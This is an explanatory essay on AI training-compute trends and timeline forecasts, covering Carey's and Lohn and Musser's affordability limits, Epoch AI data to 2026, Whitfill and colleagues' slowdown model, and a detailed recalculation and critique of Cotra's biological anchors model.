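Faster chips supplied a factor of less than three, while the number of chips rose 400-fold.

When training compute doubles every 3.4 months and price-performance every two years, cheaper chips account for only one doubling in seven, and larger budgets have to supply most of the rest. If price-performance slows to a doubling every four years, cheaper chips account for one in fourteen, but compute growth barely slows as long as budgets keep growing. Slow hardware progress matters most once budgets stop growing, because further growth then depends on chips again.

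### Forecasts of when the money would run out

Two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) how long the trend could remain affordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs, at about $10 million and assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, until it reached the most that anyone could pay.

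| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | How long the trend lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | About 3.5–4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | About 5–6 years |
| The US government, with new chips that make computation a further 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | About 8–10 years |

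Carey's formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold gains in compute per year, but it is the number of years each tenfold gain takes. Correcting this small error shortens the company's limit to about 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government's to about 4.5 to 5.5. Carey presented all his figures as upper limits and said the trend could end sooner, for example if AI research turned out to be less profitable than expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

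Carey also asked which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. With that much computation, an AI that had learning methods as efficient as the brain's and similar data and built-in knowledge should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can learn. Using 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, he got about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. The lowest estimate gave only 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, and the highest gave far more than anyone could afford.

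Later in 2018, Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could be bad news for anyone who expected powerful AI soon. If people had underestimated how fast computing power was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last. Researchers in other fields usually worry when spending rises quickly and results do not keep pace. Drug companies, for instance, have made only steady progress despite exponentially growing research budgets. Garfinkel thought AI forecasters needed a clear reason to treat their field differently.

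One possible reason was that a known amount of computation might be nearly enough for human-level AI. Faster growth would then reach that amount sooner, however poor the returns had been along the way. Garfinkel thought such an argument was possible but very hard to make convincingly. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to both writers, agreed that the default response should be to lower one's estimate of progress in algorithms. But it raised the question of what would follow if computing power passed the brain's level before the trend ended. The disagreement therefore depended on how much computation human-level AI needs, which nobody knew.

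By 2022 the limits looked much closer. In *AI and Compute*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of continuing the trend from the rates Google charged to rent its AI chips. By October 2024, the largest training run would cost more than the whole Apollo program spent in a year, adjusted for the size of the economy, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026 instead. Even if it doubled every two years, that would happen in May 2027, less than a year after the original date.

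Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already broken. They also named two obstacles that more money could not quickly remove: a limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of processors. They expected later progress to come more from better algorithms and from applications than from more computing power.

### The price of fewer errors

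Neil Thompson, who had earlier described the split between fast and slow lanes in computing, studied what developers gained from the extra computation. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,058 research papers on neural networks. They compared the computation used with error rates on standard tests of image classification, object detection, question answering, translation, and recognising names in text.

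They began with a theoretical minimum. Errors fall at best with the square root of the amount of training data, so halving them takes four times as much data. The networks they considered also need more parameters as the data grow, and the cost of training is proportional to the data times the parameters. Four times as much of each makes 16 times as much computation. In general, if performance means the inverse of the error rate,

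computation ∝ performance^k,

where k is at least 4 in theory.

The measured values were worse. Many papers gave little information about their hardware, so Thompson and colleagues used two measures of computation: the operations needed for a single pass through the network, and the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. For image classification, k was about 9 on the first measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9, and about 14 on the second. Halving the error rate therefore took roughly 500 to 16,000 times as much computation. For three of the other tasks, k was around 50, which made it practically impossible to halve the error rate by adding computation.

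They then extended the curves to lower error rates, using one formula with a fixed exponent and another in which computation grows exponentially with performance.

| Target | Cost with a fixed exponent | Cost with exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, errors from 11.5% to 5% | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| Image classification, errors from 11.5% to 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| Question answering, errors from 4.6% to 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |
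| Question answering, errors from 4.6% to 1% | $10¹⁰ | $10³² |

Thompson and colleagues used these sums, which they did not expect anyone to pay, to measure how much more efficient the methods would have to become. They concluded that progress along current lines was quickly becoming unsustainable and that researchers would have to find far more efficient methods, perhaps outside neural networks.

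The extrapolations are much less well supported than the measured link with computation. Both formulas fitted the data about equally well, yet the costs they predict for the easier image target differ by a factor of 100 million. In the single-pass data, computation explained only 43% of the variation in image classification performance, so networks with similar computation often performed quite differently. The papers also came from researchers with many different aims, and a typical project does not show the cheapest way to reach a given error rate.

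Better algorithms are the other difficulty. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of progress in algorithms were worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would make up for the 100,000-fold increase in computing power otherwise needed to reach a 5% error rate in 15 years, and a hundredfold larger budget would shorten that to nine. They doubted that the rate applied to the best systems, and they suspected that finding better algorithms itself required more computation. A 2025 model of AI progress assumed that it does.

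A fixed test can make progress look more expensive than it is. Eliminating a model's last few errors on an image test may cost a lot and be worth very little, while the same computation used on a different kind of model produces abilities that the test does not measure. The largest projects had moved from images to games by the mid-2010s, and then to language.

### The warnings against the record to 2026

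The 3.4-month doubling trend ended, and Brockman's forecast failed, although money was available to continue it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had used almost three years earlier. Had the trend continued, the increase would have been more than 500-fold. Lohn and Musser estimated that training GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was probably unusually large for its time, so a trend ending with it would overstate the underlying growth.

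Fast growth then resumed at a lower rate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and is now about 10,000 times greater. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is about 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used, which gives an average doubling time of eight months from 2017 to 2025.

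The computation used to train Grok 4 also came close to Carey's median estimate for 18 years of human brain activity, but about seven years after he wrote, rather than within 3.5 years. Reaching that amount is a weak test of whether AI has reached human level, because Carey's comparison assumed learning methods as efficient as the brain's.

No single training run has come near his spending limits. Using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have therefore grown much more slowly than 3.5-fold a year. But developers now publish so little about their training that the largest runs may be missing from the data.

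Total spending has come much closer to its limits. In 2018 OpenAI pointed out that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so absolute limits were still far away. In 2026 capital spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output, or about 3% of US GDP. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That budget also pays for research and for serving customers, whereas Carey's $20 billion limit for a company applied to one experiment.

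Budgets grew so much mainly because of revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI says that computing power leads to better models, which bring in customers, whose payments buy more computing power. OpenAI's revenue and computing power have risen together, but this doesn't show how much of the revenue came from having more chips, since the company also bought chips because demand was growing. Carey had allowed that economic gains from AI might pay for continued growth, but only in an extreme scenario in which the whole economy grew tenfold a year.

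The critics were right that growth could not continue at its 2012 to 2018 rate, but AI capability kept improving after growth slowed. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

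METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. It puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. That month METR also corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

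These results count against Garfinkel's expectation that progress would soon slow and disappoint. They do not refute his point about returns, because compute has grown thousands of times over since 2018 and the gains per doubling of compute might look modest. The results also come from tests that measure some kinds of work much better than others.

### A slowdown in compute growth

The concern in 2026 is more about the total supply of computing power than the cost of one training run. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, allowing for better chips, the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of that stock at the end of the year, so they could grow faster than the total by taking a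 larger share.

Companies can expand faster than the world's total AI computing power only for a limited time. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

To keep up fourfold annual growth while performance per dollar rises 49% a year, spending would then have to rise by a factor of 4/1.49, or 2.7, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half the present size of the US economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Faster hardware progress would help, but even if performance per dollar doubled every year, spending would still have to double too.

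Training compute has also grown because developers have been training each model for longer, but this source of growth is running out. Epoch AI finds that training times have risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects them to reach around nine months by 2027, after which longer runs make little economic sense. If the other sources kept growing at the same rate, training compute would then rise about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers bought more chips to make up the difference.

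Computing power would keep growing, though more slowly, if spending stopped rising. A company that spends the same amount every year keeps adding chips to those it has, and each new generation provides more computing power per dollar. The effect of this slower growth on AI depends on how much of AI's recent progress came from the rapid increase in computing power.

### The model that moves a milestone from 2029 to 2033

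Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that effect for METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

growth per year of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is their quality and E is the computation used for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Researchers do not appear in the equation at all.

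If ideas keep getting harder to find, a constant amount of experimental computing brings slower and slower progress. To keep algorithms improving at a steady percentage rate, E has to keep growing. In the long run the rates are proportional:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's computing power, so a slowdown reduces both sources of effective compute by the same proportion. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

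For future growth, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate. On these projections, computing power grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

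A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it starts. If the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone still two doublings away in 2028 comes 14 months late, and one still six doublings away comes three and a half years late.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used nearly the same methods but different amounts of computation. The time horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. However, most of these time horizons were inferred from other tests rather than measured directly, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest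 models. If that levelling off is real, the delays become much longer, with AI that can do week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

The comparison of model families tests how training compute affects ability when the algorithms stay the same, so it provides no evidence on whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments. The historical record is equally consistent with researchers driving the improvement, because research staff grew along with computing power.

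Whitfill and colleagues tried adding researchers to the model, with about two thirds of the weight on labour and one third on computing. Halving the growth of computing power then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference was small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year, so researchers contributed little to growth even with the larger weight.

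AI that does research could change that. Suppose computing power had been quadrupling every year and now only doubles. Using Whitfill and colleagues' figures, research labour, human and artificial, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which corresponds to a little over a year of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Combined with 1.6-fold staff growth, that means research labour grows roughly fivefold a year. Even if the reported gain is accurate, this is slightly too little, but it is far more than the growth from hiring alone.

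This calculation also assumes that labour can partly replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu's data did not settle. If it cannot, the original model is close to correct. Whitfill and colleagues assume that an intelligence explosion cannot happen on fixed hardware, so their forecast applies only until AI starts to drive its own improvement in this way.

Results since their paper also raise doubts about the fixed ratio between computing power and time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Epoch AI's data don't suggest a comparable acceleration in training compute. Something other than the amount of compute, perhaps the methods behind reasoning models,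 seems to have made time horizons grow more for a given increase in compute. The evidence is incomplete, because little is known about how the leading models since early 2025 were trained.

A faster trend would also bring the forecast date forward. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings beyond the 16 hours measured in March 2026. AI would reach that length around the spring of 2028 if the doubling time were seven months, and around the middle of 2027 if it were four. In either case, AI would reach the milestone before most of the projected slowdown, and the four-year delay would largely disappear. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

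## Cotra's 2020 model, which assumed slower hardware progress

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report on "biological anchors" that forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Five years before Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown in computing power, she assumed that computation would get cheaper more slowly than it had in the twentieth century and would eventually stop getting cheaper. Her model still gave a median date of about 2052. Her hardware trend has held up well since, and her largest error was about algorithms.

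### How much computation training would take

The model treats computing power as the key bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she made six estimates by analogy with biology and weighted each one.

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Weight |
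|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs during childhood | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network comparable to the brain that learns from very short tasks | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with longer tasks | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with very long tasks | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome, learning from long tasks | 10% |
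| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor suggests | 10% |

The "horizon" is how long the model has to work before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thought and needs 22 trillion data points, which was Cotra's median estimate. If each data point takes one second, training takes

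10¹⁶ × 2.2 × 10¹³ × 1 = 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

If each takes an hour, training takes 3,600 times as much, or about 8 × 10³². GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³.

The combined distribution gives meaningful probability to anything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations, as Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers can afford more operations.

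### When developers could afford it

Cotra then forecast the three factors of effective compute. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collects most of her values.

| Input | Level in 2025 | Rate of change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ operations per dollar |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | Doubles about every 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
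| Computation needed, as algorithms improve | The 2020 estimates | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | A 100-fold to 100,000-fold reduction, depending on the anchor |

Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a compromise between two past trends. Under Moore's law, it had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but between 2008 and 2018 it had doubled only every three to four. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, so she was reluctant to project one decade's slow progress over a period several times as long. An adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100.

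She also checked whether known improvements could sustain that rate. Lennart Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), lists the gains she expected over about 20 years:

- 3-fold from more efficient transistors
- 6-fold from designing chips for deep learning, with less precise arithmetic and cheaper communication between parts
- 2-fold from spreading research costs over more years
- 2-fold from lower sale prices
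- 2-fold from economies of scale and further specialisation

Together, these gains multiply to 144-fold, or a doubling about every 2.8 years. Two of them depend on technical progress slowing down. When a chip design stays current for longer, its maker has more years to recover the cost and can charge less. Lower prices would therefore partly offset a slowdown in technology.

Beyond those 20 years, Cotra relied on improvements that nobody could yet identify and on possible successors to silicon, such as optical computing. She capped the total gain at about six orders of magnitude by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. She trusted the forecast mainly until about 2040. She called her hardware estimates the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

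To forecast spending, she started with how much companies could raise. The largest technology companies each had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and she thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this important. That suggested a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, including perhaps $100 billion for the final training run. She set a long-run spending limit of 1% of GDP by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

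Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet test their methods on it, whereas they could work directly on a narrow test like matching AlexNet.

The model puts the probability that developers can afford enough computation at about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an explanation by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the median as 2052. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

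### The model with slower hardware

A hand calculation with a simplified version of the model shows how much the date depends on hardware. The results below use Cotra's published inputs but are not her forecasts. The calculation assumes a single rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the computation needed every three years until it has fallen a thousandfold, the limit she set for the medium-horizon anchor. It also assumes US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020.

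Between 2025 and 2052, her inputs produce these gains:

- Hardware: 27 ÷ 2.5 = 10.8 doublings, or 3.3 orders of magnitude
- Spending: from $1 billion to the limit of about $540 billion, or 2.7 orders of magnitude
- Algorithms: 27 ÷ 3 = 9 halvings, or 2.7 orders of magnitude

The total by 2052, the median date, is 8.7 orders of magnitude, so the model implies a 50% chance that transformative AI needs no more than that beyond what developers could afford in 2025. The same calculation gives 1.7 orders of magnitude by 2030, when her probability is 8%, then 8.2 by 2050 (46%) and 12.7 by 2100 (78%). Linear interpolation gives probabilities for totals between these.

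| Hardware progress after 2025 | Total gain by 2100, in orders of magnitude | Median date | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed | 12.7 | 2052 | 46% | 78% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 10.9 | About 2070 | About 37% | About 65% |
| Stops | 6.3 | After 2100 | About 28% | About 35% |

In Cotra's model, halving the rate of hardware progress delays the median by about 18 years and moves 13 percentage points of probability past 2100. Stopping hardware progress moves 43 points past 2100. The delay is so long because, by the 2050s, spending has reached 1% of GDP and can grow only with the economy, and algorithms are close to their limit. Almost all further growth then has to come from hardware.

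Even with no hardware progress, the model gives about a one in three chance of transformative AI this century. Larger budgets and better algorithms would still increase effective compute by more than six orders of magnitude, which is enough if one of the lower anchors is right.

The simplification seems to change the results little. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with Rose Hadshar, ran Cotra's spreadsheet with inputs from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and experts. The superforecasters' answers implied that computation per dollar would double every 4.1 years. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and that cost to double every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the spreadsheet gave about 20% by 2050, 60% by 2100 and a median around 2090. The hand calculation gives 24%, 59% and 2088.

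In that exercise, slower growth in spending made more difference than slower hardware progress. The superforecasters' hardware figures also had a weak basis, since one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated data and so predicted prices worse than chipmakers had already achieved. The superforecasters didn't accept the model itself, either. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they put the chance below 4%, using a demanding definition that required the world economy to grow 15% in a year.

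Cotra's model could also understate the effect of slower hardware, because it assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of computing power. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments. If halving hardware progress also halved algorithmic progress, the median in the hand calculation would move to about 2076 instead of 2070.

### The 2022 revision

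Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward by ten years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reasons, none of them about hardware, were that she now had a lower bar for what would count as transformative and thought it more likely that developers could train such a system on short tasks, which favours the anchors that require less compute. Some AI systems had also improved surprisingly fast.

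Cotra later raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, but she still assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She had based her original estimate on the V100 chip, and the A100, which came out just after her report, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to run chips at about half of their peak speed, up from a third.

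In the hand calculation, lowering the starting price tenfold makes the median only about four years earlier. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because technology companies had lost much of their market value, and this moves the date later. Hardware therefore explains only a small part of her ten-year revision.

### Was her hardware forecast too optimistic?

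Barnett expected the slowdown to continue, with prices halving every three to four years or more slowly. He attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling and found it hard to imagine engineers suddenly finding a much faster technology. He considered the long record of faster progress a weak reason to expect a recovery, and the A100 an even weaker one. He gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

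Barnett also objected that Cotra had used a single number for each trend. The model allows for enormous uncertainty about how much computation AI needs but none about how fast computation gets cheaper. He thought that correcting both problems would make the forecast later and more uncertain. A reader pointed out that more uncertainty also raises the probability of early dates, and that specialised chips might make the price of computation for AI fall faster than the price of computation in general.

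Another reader pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18, which began operating in 2020, cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Someone replied that each new factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That explains why the trend has been affordable so far, but a company still has to raise the whole sum before it can sell a chip. Rising factory costs are a better argument for a cap on hardware progress, which Cotra included, than for an early slowdown.

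So far, Cotra's rate fits the evidence better than Barnett's. She assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since the early 2010s. But data from the years since 2020 can't show whether this rate will last until the 2070s, as she also assumed.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a broader objection, that the results of Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The hand calculation partly supports this. Without hardware progress, the probability by 2100 falls from 78% to 35%, so the model's confidence about this century depends largely on that progress. The near-term forecasts depend on it less, since hardware supplies only 0.6 of the 1.7 orders of magnitude gained by 2030.

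### A forecast of under 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were far more sceptical in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They asked when AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the results.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
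| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AI that matches a person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% |
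| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not prevent it | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The lowest is for running costs, and it relies partly on an expectation that chips will improve by about 27% a year. At that rate, computation would become about 120 times cheaper over 20 years, compared with 256 times at Cotra's rate and about 2,900 times if the 49% annual growth of 2023 to 2025 lasted that long.

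But hardware accounts for less of their scepticism than that low figure suggests. If low running costs were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5%, and if the expansion of chips and electricity were also certain, it would rise to 5.4%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from algorithms, learning speed, robots and possible disasters.

The weakness of multiplying so many estimates is that a modest excess of pessimism at each step produces a very low total. Ten conditions at 90% each have a 35% chance of all being met, but ten at 60% each have a 0.6% chance. The conditions are also related. An AI able to do nearly all intellectual work would help engineers design robots and build power plants, so those steps become much more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their probabilities to allow for this, and the dispute is over whether 60% for robots and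 46% for production are high enough to do so. Their definition is also stricter than some others. An AI that automated most scientific research without robots could be transformative in Cotra's sense but not in theirs.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought Cotra was wrong, but because her date was too late. In a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", he rejected dating AI by comparing computers with biology. He didn't trust the anchors, because people can't infer how much computation a very different kind of system will need from how much a brain or evolution used. He also expected new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent.

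*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this type of forecast to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Supercomputers had reached his estimate of the brain's speed by then, but human-level AI had not arrived.

Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date. If deep learning kept working well, he reasoned, it would produce powerful AI before the 2050s. If it did not, researchers would have about 30 years to find something better, and probably would. Cotra's model leaves little room for such a discovery, since it assumes that algorithms improve only gradually and only up to a limit.

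Cotra's defenders accepted many of the weaknesses and still found the model useful. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. He argued that even if the exact estimates were wrong, developers could probably afford extremely large amounts of computation this century, including amounts near the high end of what AI might need. Barnett replied that this conclusion depended mainly on Cotra's fast hardware trend. Under her own more conservative assumptions, developers would not get close to the evolution anchor by 2100.

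If Yudkowsky is right, hardware trends are a poor guide to the date, whether progress is fast or slow. A new method could reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude at once, which would matter far more than whether prices halve every 2.5 or 5 years. But we can't use his argument to calculate when such a method will appear.

### Her inputs in 2026

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about most of her premises, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but he no longer found a median forecast in the 2050s plausible. To find the error, he used an analysis by John Crox that compared the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model with later data from Epoch AI.

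| Input | Cotra's value | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in price-performance | 32% a year | 32% a year since the early 2010s, 49% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-2026 |
| Computation in the largest training run | 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025 |
| Improvement in algorithms | About 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |
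| Growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

The first three rows combine her published inputs with measurements from Epoch AI and Poleg, and the last two come from Alexander's review. Her figure for the largest run is her price multiplied by her budget, and it was very accurate. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gave a central projection of only about 8 × 10²⁵ for 2025. But her figure was accurate because two errors cancelled out. Computation was cheaper than she had expected, and companies spent less on a single run.

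Cotra's largest error, in her estimate of algorithmic progress, accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she had left out. Alexander attributes the algorithmic error to her reliance on AlexNet. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings on it, while progress on harder tasks was much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

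An error of that size has a large effect on the forecast date. Alexander estimates that human-level AI would take about 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level takes about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes under 12. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, the forecast moved to 2030.

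In Cotra's own model, though, correcting the rate is not enough. In the hand calculation, threefold annual progress uses up the thousandfold limit on algorithms in just over six years, and the median moves only from 2052 to about 2050. Hadshar found something similar: lengthening the superforecasters' halving time for algorithms from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the results. To get a much earlier date, a forecaster also has to raise or remove the limit. Without it, the calculation gives these medians:

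- Cotra's hardware trend: about 2037
- Hardware at half speed: about 2038
- No hardware progress: about 2040

With the updated inputs, stopping hardware progress delays the median by about three years, whereas with Cotra's original inputs it pushed the median past 2100. The three-year figure assumes that algorithms can keep improving threefold a year for 15 years without any hardware progress. Nobody has seen that happen, and it seems doubtful given the evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power.

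Alexander also judged that the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, since performance had continued to improve fairly predictably with scale. But he thought Yudkowsky's two-branch argument for a date before 2050 had been basically right, and that the first branch had come true. He also thought Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had made two correct criticisms in 2022. Hobbhahn had said that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that her model was overconfident because it used fixed values for trends like this one. If she had used a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

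Some readers thought the review was too generous. One argued that reasoning models were just the kind of development Yudkowsky had meant. This critic estimated that GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the last. Much of the improvement had come from letting GPT-5 compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's model doesn't measure. Another reader replied that this was a one-time gain worth about two years of progress. Longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace growth in training for long.

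Alexander had argued that the strangest anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and the most plausible anchor alone would give almost the same date. The same critic replied that a method that produces absurd estimates at both ends gives no reason to trust the ones in the middle. For example, more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematode worms, which are little help in estimating how much computation it takes to produce a human mind.
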